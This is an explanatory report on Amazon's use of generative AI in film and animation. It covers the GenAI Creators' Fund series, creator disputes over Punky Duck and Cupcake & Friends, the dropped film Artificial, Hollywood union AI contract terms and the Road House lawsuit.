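Researchers would then have to compare Amazon's AI-assisted productions with similar ones that did not use AI. Otherwise they might credit AI with jobs that came from a larger budget, or blame it for jobs that disappeared because the streaming boom ended. They would also need to account for shows that Amazon decided not to make. If Amazon moved money from three ordinary series to five AI-assisted ones, researchers would have to subtract the work lost on the three from the work created on the five.

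Cheng would be right in the sense that matters most to workers if total paid days rose while wages held steady. If there were more jobs but fewer paid days, he would be right only about "job totals". Amazon has budgets and payroll records for the productions it makes itself, and it could publish yearly totals for each occupation without revealing what any star earns.

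## Whether creators stay in charge

Cheng had promised that people would keep making the creative decisions. On 27 May 2026 Amazon announced the first series from its AI programme, all three of them animated. Within two days the creator of one series had quit, and the artist who had invented the main character of another was calling for a boycott.

### The GenAI Creators' Fund

All three series came out of the GenAI Creators' Fund, which Amazon MGM Studios runs with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Chosen creators get money and the use of Project Nara, the studio's AI toolkit. Some grants pay for short films and proofs of concept (samples that show whether an idea works). TheWrap reported that these grants go to creators who have an online audience but have not had professional tools. Established film-makers can also take part. Technology start-ups get advice from the studio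 and AWS and test their products on real productions, according to Broadcast's *Amazon MGM & AWS created fund*.

The first teams had at most eight weeks to make a short film, and a deadline that short affects who is in charge. AI produces a shot quickly, but a director still needs time to review it, reject it and have someone correct it. The less time a team has for this, the more often it will settle for what the software generates.

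Amazon ordered these series:

- *Punky Duck*, from the animator Jorge R. Gutierrez, about a punk duck and a cat in a Los Angeles full of aliens and giant monsters.
- *Cupcake & Friends*, from BuzzFeed Studios, about a cupcake and her friends at a sleepover.
- *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, from Albie Hecht of the children's media company pocket.watch, about a young K-pop group that travels through space to give a concert.

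Only *Punky Duck* was a new idea. The cupcake character came from a web series, and *Love, Diana* builds on Diana, an online star who works with pocket.watch. Cheng had argued that cheaper production would let Amazon back stranger ideas, but the choice of series only weakly supported that argument, even before *Punky Duck* collapsed.

Cheng told *Variety*, "The most important thing to remember is, we're human-centric," as quoted in The A.V. Club's *Web series creator reasonably disgusted that her show was sold to Amazon*. Cartoon Brew's *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects*, however, asked how much creative control artists would keep once studios moved from experiments to large productions.

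### Three days of "Punky Duck"

Gutierrez created *El Tigre* for Nickelodeon and *Maya and the Three* for Netflix, and directed the film *The Book of Life*. He was a surprising recruit. According to *Jorge Gutierrez faces backlash over use of AI in ‘Punky Duck’* (2026), he had mocked AI in memes every year from 2023 to 2025, and in 2025 he called it a "mutant AI cockroach".

He later said he had watched generative AI move into animation studios and thought artists needed a say in its use. "I'm going to make sure this is driven by artists," he recalled thinking, in a *Variety* interview that GeekTyrant's *Animator Jorge Gutiérrez Quickly Killed His Own Amazon Show After Death Threats* summarised in September. Amazon also offered him faster approval than older studios had. It approved *Punky Duck* two months after his first pitch, while he had needed more than a decade to get *The Book of Life*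 approved.

- Wednesday 27 May: Amazon announces the series. On stage at the AI on the Lot conference, Gutierrez compares working with AI to "having sex and then they hand you the baby". Fans and animators accuse him of betraying artists, and someone edits his Wikipedia page to call him a "sellout". He tells Cartoon Brew that the series is "a big experiment" and that he will be as cautious as possible with AI.
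- Thursday 28 May: Gutierrez posts that he will leave his comments open so that people can "get it all out", but that he will report death threats and anyone who threatens his family, according to Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program*. Guillermo del Toro, who produced *The Book of Life*, spends the day promoting animation "made by humans for humans". He does not name Gutierrez, Kotaku (2026) noted.
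- Friday 29 May: Gutierrez announces that he has left the programme and will not make *Punky Duck*. He offers his "sincerest apology to those I upset" and promises to do better.

The threats targeted Gutierrez's wife as well as him, and someone published the family's home address. GeekTyrant's summary leaves little doubt that this drove his decision. Gutierrez said he had meant well but was putting his family through hell.

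Amazon did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash*. The only account of its reply to Gutierrez comes from him. He said the studio told him to "do whatever is best for your family". If so, Amazon let him end the series, though it could have tried to hold him to an agreement or looked for another director.

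By September Gutierrez was defending his original reasoning, although his apology in May reads like a change of mind. He said artists who try to join the discussions are "crucified", and predicted that without artists there "a lot of bad decisions are going to get made". His withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that he came to agree with his critics or found Amazon's tools hard to control, especially as he left before the production could test either point.

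Many of those critics objected to his taking part. They feared that respected creators would make AI-assisted animation acceptable and so speed its adoption, Cartoon Brew reported. Gutierrez thought studios would adopt it anyway. Both could be right, in which case the value of his involvement depends on what he could have decided. As the creator of *Punky Duck*, he might have chosen which drawings people made and which the software made. Nothing he said suggests that he had any power over the data Amazon's suppliers used to train their models, or over the terms Amazon would offer a less famous animator. He spoke of artists being "guaranteed a seat at the table", but a guarantee that depends on one director would no longer protect them once that director left.

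### "Cupcake & Friends" and the artist who said no

Loryn Brantz, an author and illustrator, created Cuppy, a wide-eyed cupcake who swears, while on staff at BuzzFeed. She had drawn the character for a different project when the head of BuzzFeed's Media Labs division came across it, according to *Meet the Three SVA Alumni Behind BuzzFeed’s ‘Good Advice Cupcake’* (Ferguson, 2019). The two then turned Cuppy into an animated web series, *The Good Advice Cupcake*.

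On the day of Amazon's announcement, Brantz wrote on Instagram that she was "horrified and disgusted". Her full statement appears in Cartoon Brew's *‘Good Advice Cupcake’ Creator Loryn Brantz Condemns BuzzFeed’s AI Animation Plans*. She said BuzzFeed had repeatedly assured her it would never do anything with Cuppy without her input. When somebody leaked news of the talks to her, she pleaded with Jonah Peretti, then BuzzFeed's chief executive, not to go ahead. By her account, Peretti tried to get her to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and she refused.

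BuzzFeed replied that it would have loved Brantz to be involved. It said it had told her that people would develop the writing, storytelling and animation, with AI as a tool to help them, but that she opposed AI in every form. It added that her opposition "cannot determine how BuzzFeed develops IP [intellectual property] that it owns". BuzzFeed neither confirmed nor denied the promise she described. Amazon had not responded publicly to the protests, according to Graphika's analysis of the online reaction, *Reactionary Fandoms Post Outrage at Amazon MGM Studios’ AI-Assisted Animation Program* (2026).

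BuzzFeed's claim to own Cuppy is probably sound. Under US copyright law, when employees create something as part of their job, the employer counts as the author and owns the work from the start, unless they have agreed otherwise in writing. The answer could be different if Brantz had drawn Cuppy outside her duties, but her statement did not argue that. She complained that BuzzFeed had broken its word. A spoken promise can sometimes bind a company, but whoever relies on it must prove what the company said and that it meant to be bound.

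BuzzFeed owns Cuppy, so it can license the character without Brantz's consent. Both sides can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether Brantz was wronged. Many European countries give artists "moral rights", which let them object to a distortion of their work even after they have sold it. US law gives commercial cartoons almost no such protection, especially those that employees draw for an employer. Brantz said Cuppy, a cartoon cupcake, was based on her own personality. An actor can refuse to let a studio copy their face, but an artist has no similar right over a character based on their personality.

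Cheng's assurances did not help her either. Amazon had promised that writers and character designers would take part at every stage, but its "creator in the loop" model does not require them to include the person who created the character, so BuzzFeed can hire other people.

Two months earlier, BuzzFeed had backed down in a dispute with another creator. On 5 March 2026 Kyra Kupetsky quit *Chikn Nuggit*, the popular BuzzFeed web series she had created, saying the company was going to require the character "to be fed into AI for a project". Fans protested. The Daily Dot's *Bullying works* (2026) reported that by 16 March Kupetsky had said BuzzFeed would not force the series to use AI. She was still making the series when she objected, so BuzzFeed risked losing both her and her audience's goodwill. Brantz had already left the company, so she had no work to withhold.

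### What animators said

Billy West, who has voiced Bugs Bunny and the hero of *Futurama*, objected to how AI models are made. He described a machine that throws the collective work of millions of artists and writers into a blender and produces things on command, and called people who use it thieves of souls. His remarks appear in Spanish in GDA's *La IA vuelve a generar debate, ahora en la animación* (2026), an article from the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio.

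The Chilean animators in the same article wanted AI regulated rather than stopped. Patricio Escala, whose studio Punk Robot made the prize-winning short *Bear Story*, said the lack of regulation was pushing people into opposing camps. He recommended looking to Danish copyright law for ways to protect artists' work and each person's identity. Bito Riveros, who founded the studio Digital Genki, thought nobody could escape AI, but he said it came close to plagiarism because it draws on styles that other people created.

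Senior figures at the big American studios emphasize authorship. Pete Docter, Pixar's chief creative officer, believes that AI can be useful if artists make the creative decisions. But letting AI do an artist's work, he thinks, robs that person "of the chance to say something". Cheng has said much the same, so Amazon and its critics disagree less about the principle than about how far artists can trust a studio to follow it when a deadline is close.

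The Animation Guild appears to have made no public statement about the fund. It had responded to Disney's deal with OpenAI in an open letter arguing that animators deserved to know how Disney would use their contributions, Cartoon Brew reported. In its last contract talks with the studios, the Guild had also tried to restrict AI training on artwork its members produce at work, but it failed, according to Perkins Coie's *Why Studios Training AI on Artist Work Has Risks*.

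That failure matters because of fine-tuning, in which a studio trains an existing model further on a particular set of drawings. The model can then produce new images that match a character's design or an artist's style. Connie He's team stayed in control when it used this method on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. But a studio could also pay a designer for a few weeks, train a model on the designs and produce later episodes with much less of the designer's time. Although a human artist sets the style in both cases, the series designer would have control at the beginning and perhaps none afterwards.

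Opposition to AI was widespread among animators well before the fund. According to Clownfish TV, a commentary newsletter, a 2024 Animation Guild report found that 67 per cent of members opposed the use of AI at work and 61 per cent were extremely concerned about their job prospects. These figures help explain the anger at Gutierrez, but they don't measure members' views of Amazon's plan. The size of the online protest doesn't either, because many posters were fans. Graphika counted 4.1 million views of Gutierrez's withdrawal but only 52,400 of Brantz's statement, although her case raised the clearer question about a creator's rights.

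### How newcomers learn the trade

In 2024 Gutierrez himself warned that relying on AI could damage the career ladder for young animators, IndieWire reported. *Threats Silenced Punky Duck*, by markspierce, describes how critics used that warning against Gutierrez.

Animators have traditionally learned by doing the simpler parts of other people's scenes. A senior animator draws the main poses of a movement, and a junior "in-betweener" draws the frames that connect them. The junior earns a wage while learning how an expert makes a character seem heavy or nervous. Software can take over this work relatively easily because the senior animator has already made the important choices. Amazon says experienced people become more valuable once they have AI tools. But if a studio stops hiring juniors, in ten or fifteen years it may have too few people with the experience and judgement to correct the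 software.

BuzzFeed likened its use of AI to Walt Disney's adoption of Xerox technology, which it said had made in-betweening easier. Disney actually used the process mainly to copy animators' pencil drawings onto the transparent sheets that went under the camera. Inkers, most of them women, had previously traced the drawings by hand, and the studio needed far fewer of them afterwards. The animators kept control of their drawings, and some liked seeing their own lines on the screen. The example supports both BuzzFeed's claim that a machine can leave artists in charge and the critics' claim that it can put other artists out of work.

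Supporters of AI answer that it will open the trade to people who could never get in before. Gizmodo (2026) describes the hope that it could give aspiring animators the professional tools and teaching they lack. This is plausible for someone who can't afford a crew. Amazon's fund does less for beginners, because its grants for shorts go to people who already have an audience, and outsiders cannot use Nara. The fund may give a successful YouTube creator a first chance at a television series, but it offers nothing to an art-school graduate looking for a first studio job. Access to a tool also doesn't replace years of correction from a better animator.

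### The two remaining series

As of early December 2026, Amazon appears not to have released *Cupcake & Friends* or *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, or announced release dates for them. *Castle Walls*, the AI-generated series that Barmack described in October, did not come from the fund.

Without a finished episode, nobody outside the productions can judge how much the artists controlled. The credits will eventually show how many writers, designers, animators and voice actors worked on each series, but not how often they overruled the software. Nara's records of human input might show that if Amazon published them.

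### Why Amazon dropped "Artificial"

The dispute over *Artificial* concerned a film about AI, not the use of AI to make one. Luca Guadagnino's $40 million drama stars Andrew Garfield as OpenAI head Sam Altman and tells how Altman lost his job and got it back within days in 2023. The case matters here because a studio can leave people in charge of making a film and still decide whether to release it.

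The screenwriter Simon Rich pitched the film to Amazon in 2024, and Guadagnino joined around June 2025. About five months later, Amazon agreed to supply OpenAI with cloud computing in a deal worth $38 billion, according to *Amazon’s Boss Explains Why the Sam Altman Movie Got Axed* (Strange, 2026). Its $50 billion investment in OpenAI followed in February 2026. Knapp wrote that the film was in post-production when Amazon dropped it in June and had reportedly had test screenings.

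At first, Amazon said only that a different studio would serve the film better. The newsletter company Puck reported that Mike Hopkins, who runs Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, decided to drop the film after watching a cut. The Daily Beast's *Trump-Friendly Studio Abruptly Drops Movie About Tech Giant* repeats that report and adds Puck's description of a draft script, in which a computer scientist calls Altman "one of the most manipulative people on the planet".

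Hopkins explained the decision at a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference in early November. He said the film "just didn't quite match our expectations" of what Amazon had approved, and that another company would do a better job of marketing it. "I made the decision," he said, and he denied that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had weighed in. The interviewer did not ask whether Altman had. Strange considers that the main question and doubts that either man would have answered truthfully.

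Many people in Hollywood suspected that Altman had used the business relationship to get the film stopped. TheWrap's Cheng and Loving treated the decision as the starkest case yet of a technology company putting business before creative freedom. Guadagnino was more guarded, telling Italian television that such "industrial policies" were not new and recalling that CBS had dropped *The Reagans*, a miniseries, after political protests in 2003. "The issue isn't artificial intelligence itself," he said. "It's the people controlling it." His remarks appear in The News International's *Lucas Guadagnino breaks silence on Amazon axing his AI movie* (2026).

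The suspicion is reasonable because the film's budget was less than a thousandth of Amazon's investment in OpenAI. An executive would not have needed a call from Altman to know that the investment mattered more to the company. Hopkins's explanation that the film did not match Amazon's expectations doesn't remove the suspicion, because that would also be true if the film's portrait of Altman was harsher than Amazon had expected.

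Other facts fit his account better. Amazon kept the film for about seven months after the cloud deal and four months after announcing the investment. Netflix, Focus Features and A24 reportedly turned the film down too, which suggests that it was hard to sell, although they may have had their own reasons to avoid offending an AI company. Amazon also let another distributor, Neon, take the film within weeks, when it could have blocked the release if it wanted to suppress the film. Amazon's motive is not established. No public evidence shows that Altman or anyone else at OpenAI asked Amazon to drop the film, or confirms that Hopkins would have dropped it without the investment.

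Neon plans to release *Artificial* on 25 December 2026. Strange argues that the move to Neon has still hidden the film from a mass audience. He points out that Neon's *Parasite* opened in a few hundred cinemas at most, while Amazon's *Project Hail Mary* opened in 4,000. The comparison exaggerates the loss, since *Parasite* was in Korean and *Project Hail Mary* was a far more obvious blockbuster. But Neon is much smaller than Amazon, and *Artificial* will open on the same day as a new *Jumanji* film.

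### Control over tools, story, character and release

Cheng promised that people make the decisions, but was vague about which people. They could be Hopkins or the BuzzFeed executives who licensed Cuppy, rather than the creators. Whether the creators were in charge depended on the decision.

| Creator | Tools | Story | Character | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutierrez, *Punky Duck* | Could refuse Amazon's AI by leaving; control during production never tested | His own idea, but production never tested his control | His own invention; the terms of ownership are not public | Stopped the series before there was anything to release |
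| Brantz, *Cupcake & Friends* | None | None in the new series | None in law, if BuzzFeed owns Cuppy as it says | None |
| Guadagnino, *Artificial* | Not in dispute | Apparently a good deal | Not in dispute; the film portrays real people | None at Amazon; Neon's purchase rescued the film |

Hopkins's own explanation suggests that Guadagnino controlled the story. If the finished film surprised Amazon, its director must have had enough freedom to make a film the company did not expect.

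All three could walk away or speak out, but only Gutierrez could end a production by doing so. BuzzFeed could make *Cupcake & Friends* without Brantz because it owned the character and could hire other artists. A written right to approve new uses of Cuppy would have let her block the show, but she says BuzzFeed had told her she would never need one.

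## What the 2023 strikes won, applied to Amazon's tools

By her own account, Brantz had only BuzzFeed's word, but writers, performers and crew members on Amazon's union productions have written terms on AI. If a company breaks those terms, the union can take it to arbitration, a private hearing with a binding result. The writers' and actors' terms date from 2023, and those for crews and animators from 2024. The 2026 contracts mostly built on them. WGA West's *Know Your Rights* confirms that the writers' latest contract keeps every AI protection from 2023.

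### The writers' terms

In 2023 the guild sought bans on AI writing and training, and also demanded that AI not be used as source material, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. It won rules on writing and source material but no ban on training.

The rules are in Article 72 of the contract, set out in the writers' memorandum of agreement with the studios (WGA, 2023). Because AI is not a person, it cannot be a "writer", and the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories and scripts that earn a writer pay and credit. This definition protects wages because a new screenplay has a higher minimum fee than a rewrite. Without it, a studio might generate a poor script, call it the first draft and hire someone to fix it at the lower rate. WGA East's *Artificial Intelligence* tells members that under Article 72 the person hired counts as the screenplay's first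 writer.

A company must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated text. It cannot make them use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it can make them use software that checks for plagiarism. Writers who want to use AI need the company's consent and must follow its policies. What they produce then counts as their own literary material, so the contract allows a largely machine-written script if both sides agree. Each company must discuss its use of AI with the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks.

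The writers' union and the studios did not settle their dispute over AI training. Writers who retained certain rights in their scripts can still claim that those rights cover training AI on the scripts. The contract therefore leaves open whether Amazon needed any writer's permission to train Nara's models on the studio's existing property.

### The performers' terms

The memorandum that ended the actors' strike has separate rules for replicas of performers, replicas of background actors, and synthetics.

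| What the producer uses | Whose consent it needs | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made on the job, in the same production | The performer's, for the scan and for new scenes | The days the performer would have worked |
| Replica made on the job, in another production | The performer's, for each new use | A negotiated fee, no lower than the daily minimum |
| Replica made without the performer's involvement | The performer's, before use | A negotiated fee, with no set minimum |
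| Background actor's replica, in the same production | The background actor's, for the scan and for new scenes | A day's pay for a separate scanning day; more only if the replica plays a principal role |
| Synthetic | Nobody's, unless the prompt uses a performer's name and facial feature to create a recognisable one | Whatever the union can negotiate, which may be nothing |

A producer must give a performer 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at the time of hiring if that comes later. The performer must sign or initial the consent separately from the rest of the contract. The consent must include a "reasonably specific description" of how the producer will use the replica, so a general permission to do anything with an actor's face would not be enough.

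If a production hires an actor for one day at $2,000 and then uses a replica in scenes that would have taken four more days, it owes the actor another $8,000, plus residuals. The producer estimates the number of days and must do so in good faith, using objective criteria. Actors get nothing extra if their contracts already cover those days or if they work under Schedule F, the terms for performers who receive a large flat fee for a film.

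Other exceptions are broader. A producer does not need consent for a replica or an alteration if the scene remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It can also change a performance without consent for purposes such as make-up, continuity, timing or an "adjustment in dialogue". These exceptions let editors do routine work without asking permission, but the contract does not define how extensive an adjustment can be.

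For a single production, the company can ask for consent when it hires the performer, and the AI terms don't stop it from hiring someone else if the performer refuses. For a later production, it generally has to wait and ask again, but for a planned group of films, such as a trilogy, it can get consent for all of them at the start if it describes each use. The rule for background actors is stricter, and the company can't get their consent for later productions when it hires them.

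The rules on synthetics are much weaker. A producer that casts one in a human role in place of a performer must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The union can ask for money but cannot veto the casting. The contract also defines a synthetic as a figure that no real person voices, so a producer could argue that an AI-made actor with a human voice requires no notice.

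An arbitrator who finds that a company broke the rules on digital replicas or synthetic performers can award only money, so the union cannot use these rules to have a shot removed or a release stopped.

### Why some actors voted no

SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) urged members to accept the deal, which the union expected to bring more than $1 billion in new pay and benefit funding. The booklet described the consent and payment rules for replicas as crucial protections. In December 2023, 78 per cent of voters approved the deal, on a turnout of about 27 per cent. Two months earlier, 99 per cent of voting writers had approved their own contract.

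AI was the main complaint among the actors who objected. Justine Bateman opposed allowing synthetic performers at all. Matthew Modine, who voted against the deal on the union's national board, also cited its AI terms. Critics argued that consent means little when an unknown actor needs the job. The deal's text supports them, since it lets a company ask for consent along with the employment contract.

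The ballot covered pay, pensions and everything else in the contract, so the 22 per cent no vote does not measure opposition to AI. About 26 per cent had voted against the previous contract in 2020, when AI was hardly an issue.

Members could start voting on 14 November, while the union was still preparing the full agreement. Two days later it issued the booklet, which summarised the replica rules in detail but left out the footnote that mattered most to stunt performers. That footnote exempts dangerous stunts and scenes in which nobody can recognise the performer.

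### Directors, crews and animators

The Directors Guild reached a deal in 2023 without a strike. Its contract provides that generative AI is not a person and cannot take over members' duties. A company must consult the director before using AI for creative parts of a film but does not have to follow the director's advice.

Crew members have fewer rights. IATSE's 2024 agreement lets a company require them to use AI, which it cannot require of writers. The union contract still covers the work they do with AI, including pay and conditions. The clause against displacing other employees, which the designer Phil Saunders called unenforceable, is also in this agreement.

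The Animation Guild's 2024 agreement requires companies to notify artists when they have to use generative AI. Artists can ask to discuss alternatives, but the company decides. Some of the guild's own negotiators urged members to reject the deal, largely over AI. That December, 76 per cent voted for it.

Amazon's tools mostly generate pictures, so these agreements cover many of the people whose work the tools affect most directly. Neither agreement sets a minimum number of artists for a production that uses AI.

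### An AI outline given to a writer

Suppose an Amazon executive asks a chatbot for a two-page outline of a thriller, then hires a writer to turn it into a television script. If the hiring company has signed the WGA contract, Article 72 requires the executive to disclose where the outline came from.

In a very similar example in the memorandum, a company gives a writer an AI-generated story and asks for a teleplay, the script of a television episode. The company must pay at least the minimum for both a story and a teleplay, as if the writer had started with nothing. The AI story does not reduce the writer's credit or disqualify the writer from "separated rights", which let the originator of a story keep certain rights in it, such as publishing it as a book. If the company later hires another writer to revise the script, that writer receives the ordinary rewrite fee.

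The studio therefore still owes the writer the full minimum fee when it supplies the outline, but it can decide the story. The contract doesn't let a company require writers to run an AI program. It also doesn't give writers a right to reject an outline that someone else generated with one, and it describes a company instructing a writer to use such material.

The pay and credit rules also cover only written material. An executive could use Project Nara to give the writer 20 AI-generated pictures of the main scenes instead of an outline. Those pictures might determine the setting, the characters' appearance and the order of events, yet Article 72 does not clearly require the company to disclose that AI made them. The contract is also unclear about an outline that an executive has generated with AI and then rewritten by hand.

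Article 72 does not apply to AI text that somebody has already published. A company could try to exploit this by putting an AI-generated outline on a website before hiring the writer, but the contract forbids publishing AI text in order to evade the rules. The guild would have to prove that evasion was the company's purpose.

### A planned scene made before filming

A director preparing a car chase might use Nara to generate a rough version of the scene and try out camera positions. The directors' contract requires the company to consult the director about creative uses of AI, which is easy to do when the director uses the tool personally. The rule matters more when a studio generates the sequence first and presents it to a director who has just joined the film.

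The actors' contract has little effect at this stage. In it, SAG-AFTRA acknowledged that producers had long used digital technology to copy performers in mock-ups like this one, which the industry calls "pre-visualization", and could continue as before. Producers probably do not have to notify the union about an AI-generated driver who is not a copy of a real performer, because a production would not normally hire an actor for a mock-up.

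Storyboard artists have more to lose. On live-action films, they usually work under IATSE's contract, which would cover an artist whom the company assigns to create the AI version. But if the director makes that version alone in an afternoon, the company may not hire an artist at all. The displacement clause does not obviously help, because it protects covered employees, not artists who were never hired.

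Cheng wants directors to see near-final images on the day of filming, so it may become hard to tell a mock-up from a finished shot. If an AI-generated driver from the planning version ends up in the film in place of an actor, the rules on digital replicas and synthetic performers apply. A production that gradually polishes its mock-ups may reach that point without anyone deciding to cast a synthetic performer.

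### An AI crowd in a battle

A production can enlarge an army in several ways, and the actors' contract treats each differently.

It can film the same 50 extras in different parts of a field and combine the shots, a technique called tiling. The rules on background replicas explicitly exempt tiling.

A producer can also scan the extras and place copies of them in the battle. It must then notify each extra, give a reasonably specific description of the use, and get the extra's consent, but it does not have to pay more for additional copies. The main protection is that the producer cannot use replicas to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract covers each day, which is 25 on a television production and 85 on a film. A film with an army of 1,000 might have to hire 85 union extras before using scans for the rest. The 2023 deal raised the West Coast numbers to match those on the East Coast,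 which SAG-AFTRA expected to create 10,700 more days of covered work a year.

If the production generates the soldiers from a written prompt, there are no scans of actors to protect. The limit on replacing background actors mentions only "digital replication", so the union would have to rely on the clause about synthetics, which requires notice when a synthetic takes the place of a "performer". Elsewhere the contract treats performers and background actors as separate groups, so a producer could argue that an invented soldier replaces only a background actor. The union could answer that both groups work under the same agreement, and that the clause itself refers to concern about employment under that agreement.

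Even if the union won that argument, it would gain only a discussion about payment. The clause also covers only roles for which the producer would have hired someone under the contract, so it may not cover the 86th soldier on a film set.

The contract covers background actors only in certain parts of the United States, so moving a series such as *House of David* from Greece to Los Angeles could bring its extras under the contract for the first time.

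### A replica of a stunt performer

A stunt performer counts as a performer rather than a background actor, and so has stronger rights. If Amazon scans a woman who doubles for the star of an action series, it must give her notice, get her consent and pay her for her time. If it then uses the replica for three days' worth of ordinary fights, she should receive three more days' pay, unless her contract already covers those days.

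This would answer much of what stunt performers complained about in 2023. But the footnote missing from the union's summary exempts many stunts from the rules on *using* a replica. It covers activities that a person could not perform "without serious risk to life or health" and scenes in which the performer is not recognisable, giving a masked character as an example. Studios had customarily created such shots digitally, and the union agreed that they could continue.

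The exemption for danger is reasonable if it keeps people away from stunts that could kill them. But stunt performers make their living by doing dangerous things with careful preparation, and the contract does not specify who decides when a fall is too risky for a human. A producer who wants to save money has an incentive to classify more stunts as too risky.

The exemption for unrecognisable performers could reach even further. A good double is hard to recognise because the audience is supposed to see the star. Read literally, the footnote removes the payment for using a double's replica in the same production and the requirement to ask again before using it in another. The union could reply that the exemption covers only customary uses, and that studios did not customarily build libraries of stunt performers' scans and reuse them from film to film.

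The pay formula refers to the performer's daily rate, but stunt performers often negotiate an additional payment, known as an adjustment, for a difficult or dangerous stunt, such as a fall down stairs. The AI terms do not specify whether the adjustment is due when a replica performs the stunt.

### An AI-made cartoon

It is harder to tell how the 2023 strike gains apply to *Cupcake & Friends* and *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, because both come from outside companies and it is not publicly clear which union contracts cover them.

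If the company that hires the artists has signed with the Animation Guild, it must notify them when it requires them to use AI and discuss alternatives if they ask. It can still use the tools over their objections. It can also train a model on an artist's designs, because the guild won no limit on that. Writers on the series may belong to the Animation Guild rather than the WGA, in which case Article 72 does not protect them.

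Voice actors have a separate SAG-AFTRA contract for television animation, which members approved in March 2024. It defines a "voice actor" as a human being. A producer that uses a synthetic voice instead must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Cheng's assurance about human actors in Amazon's animated series therefore went further than the contract required.

The main film and television contract would help even less. It exempts non-human characters that producers generate without a performer, so a talking cupcake in a live-action film would not count as a synthetic. Whether its rule on synthetics applies also depends on when a production begins "principal photography", the main period of filming, which a series made entirely with AI may never have.

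### The "Road House" lawsuit

*Complaint* (Hill, 2024) alleges that Amazon and its MGM studio used AI to copy actors' voices for the 2024 remake of *Road House* in order to get around the actors' strike. R. Lance Hill, who wrote the original film's script under the name David Lee Henry, filed the lawsuit on 27 February 2024, a few weeks before the remake reached Prime Video.

The case is about copyright. Hill sold his script to United Artists in 1986, and US law allows many authors to reclaim such rights after 35 years. He gave notice that he would take them back on 11 November 2023. The studio said the law did not apply because Hill had written the script as a "work made for hire" for his own company. Hill says the company was a formality and never employed him.

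He alleges that Amazon nevertheless set itself a deadline of 10 November to finish the remake. Actors often re-record poorly captured lines after filming, but SAG-AFTRA members were on strike until 9 November. According to the complaint, the companies used AI to replicate the actors' voices instead, knowingly breaking their agreements with the actors' and directors' unions.

An Amazon spokesperson called the lawsuit "completely without merit" and said "the film does not use any AI in place of actors' voices," in a statement quoted in We Got This Covered's *Amazon, AI, and ‘Road House’*. This denial covers the finished film but does not address whether anyone used AI voices temporarily in an earlier cut, which would be less serious.

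Hill's allegation has weaknesses too. He makes it "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believes it but does not know it first-hand. His complaint does not identify any line of dialogue, actor or AI program. He also has a reason to make the allegation, because a studio that rushed to finish before his deadline would look as though it took his claim seriously.

The court may never need to decide whether the allegation is true, because Hill asked it to rule on who owned the rights and whether the remake infringed his copyright, not to enforce the unions' contracts. SAG-AFTRA appears to have made no public claim over the film.

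The AI terms in the agreement that ended the strike would not have settled the matter either. They apply to performers' contracts signed from March 2024, after Amazon had finished the film. Before then, producers had promised only to try to comply where practicable. A studio that used AI voices in the same way today would usually need consent to alter a performance. It could argue that replacing a muffled line with a clear version of the same words left the scene "substantially as scripted", but that would be harder to argue for an entirely new line.

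Mondaq suggested that the dispute might encourage studios to finish remakes before the original authors can reclaim their rights. Faster production tools would make that easier, which gives writers of older films another reason to care about Amazon's plans.

In May 2024 the studio countersued Hill. He invoked California's anti-SLAPP law, which is meant to stop lawsuits that punish people for exercising their right to speak or petition, and asked the court to throw out the counterclaims. The judge refused, and Hill gave notice of appeal that November, according to Daily Journal's *Screenwriter appealing anti-SLAPP denial over 'Road House' counterclaim* (2024).

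The federal appeals court then decided in another case that people could not immediately appeal such refusals, reversing a rule it had followed for 22 years. Hill and MGM agreed to drop the appeal, and the court dismissed it on 5 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Road House’ Writer Abandons Appeal to Toss MGM Counterclaim* (2025). The studio could then pursue its claim that Hill had broken his contract. No final judgment or settlement appears to have been made public by early December 2026, and no court appears to have ruled on whether Amazon used AI voices.

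## What the 2026 contracts added and what they leave uncovered

In 2026 the unions kept the AI rules they had won in 2023 and bargained for more. SAG-AFTRA focused on performers' likenesses and synthetic performers, the WGA on the use of scripts to train AI, and the DGA on directors' authority over AI footage, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. The new terms bind the Amazon companies that signed the contracts, but the training terms appear not to cover models Amazon builds for itself.

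### How the "Tilly tax" failed

Before the talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly tax", named after Tilly Norwood. A producer that used a synthetic performer would have had to pay into a compensation fund whatever a union member would have earned in the role. The aim was to stop producers from using synthetics to cut costs, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

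The union's 2025 commercials contract already included a payment of this kind. A producer that uses a synthetic performer in a commercial with at least one human principal on camera must pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2025). A session fee is a performer's basic pay for making the commercial. The payment is due within 30 days of the first broadcast.

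The film and television studios rejected the tax. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP ruled it out because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. That is a weak reason, since a studio that never used synthetics would never pay the tax. The studios probably did not want to set a price before they knew how useful synthetics would be.

### The test for using a synthetic

The two sides instead agreed on a test, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and state that they do not intend to use a synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play, unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or series. The producer has to show that value compared with both a live performer and a digital replica.

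A producer that wants to use a synthetic performer must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the producer breaks these terms, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages, which may exceed what a human performer would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, which a producer would have to allow for when booking stages, locations and actors.

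In 2023 the union won only notice of a producer's use of a synthetic performer and a chance to bargain over payment. It can now also argue that the producer should not use one at all. Union leaders say the new terms will minimize the use of AI actors, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

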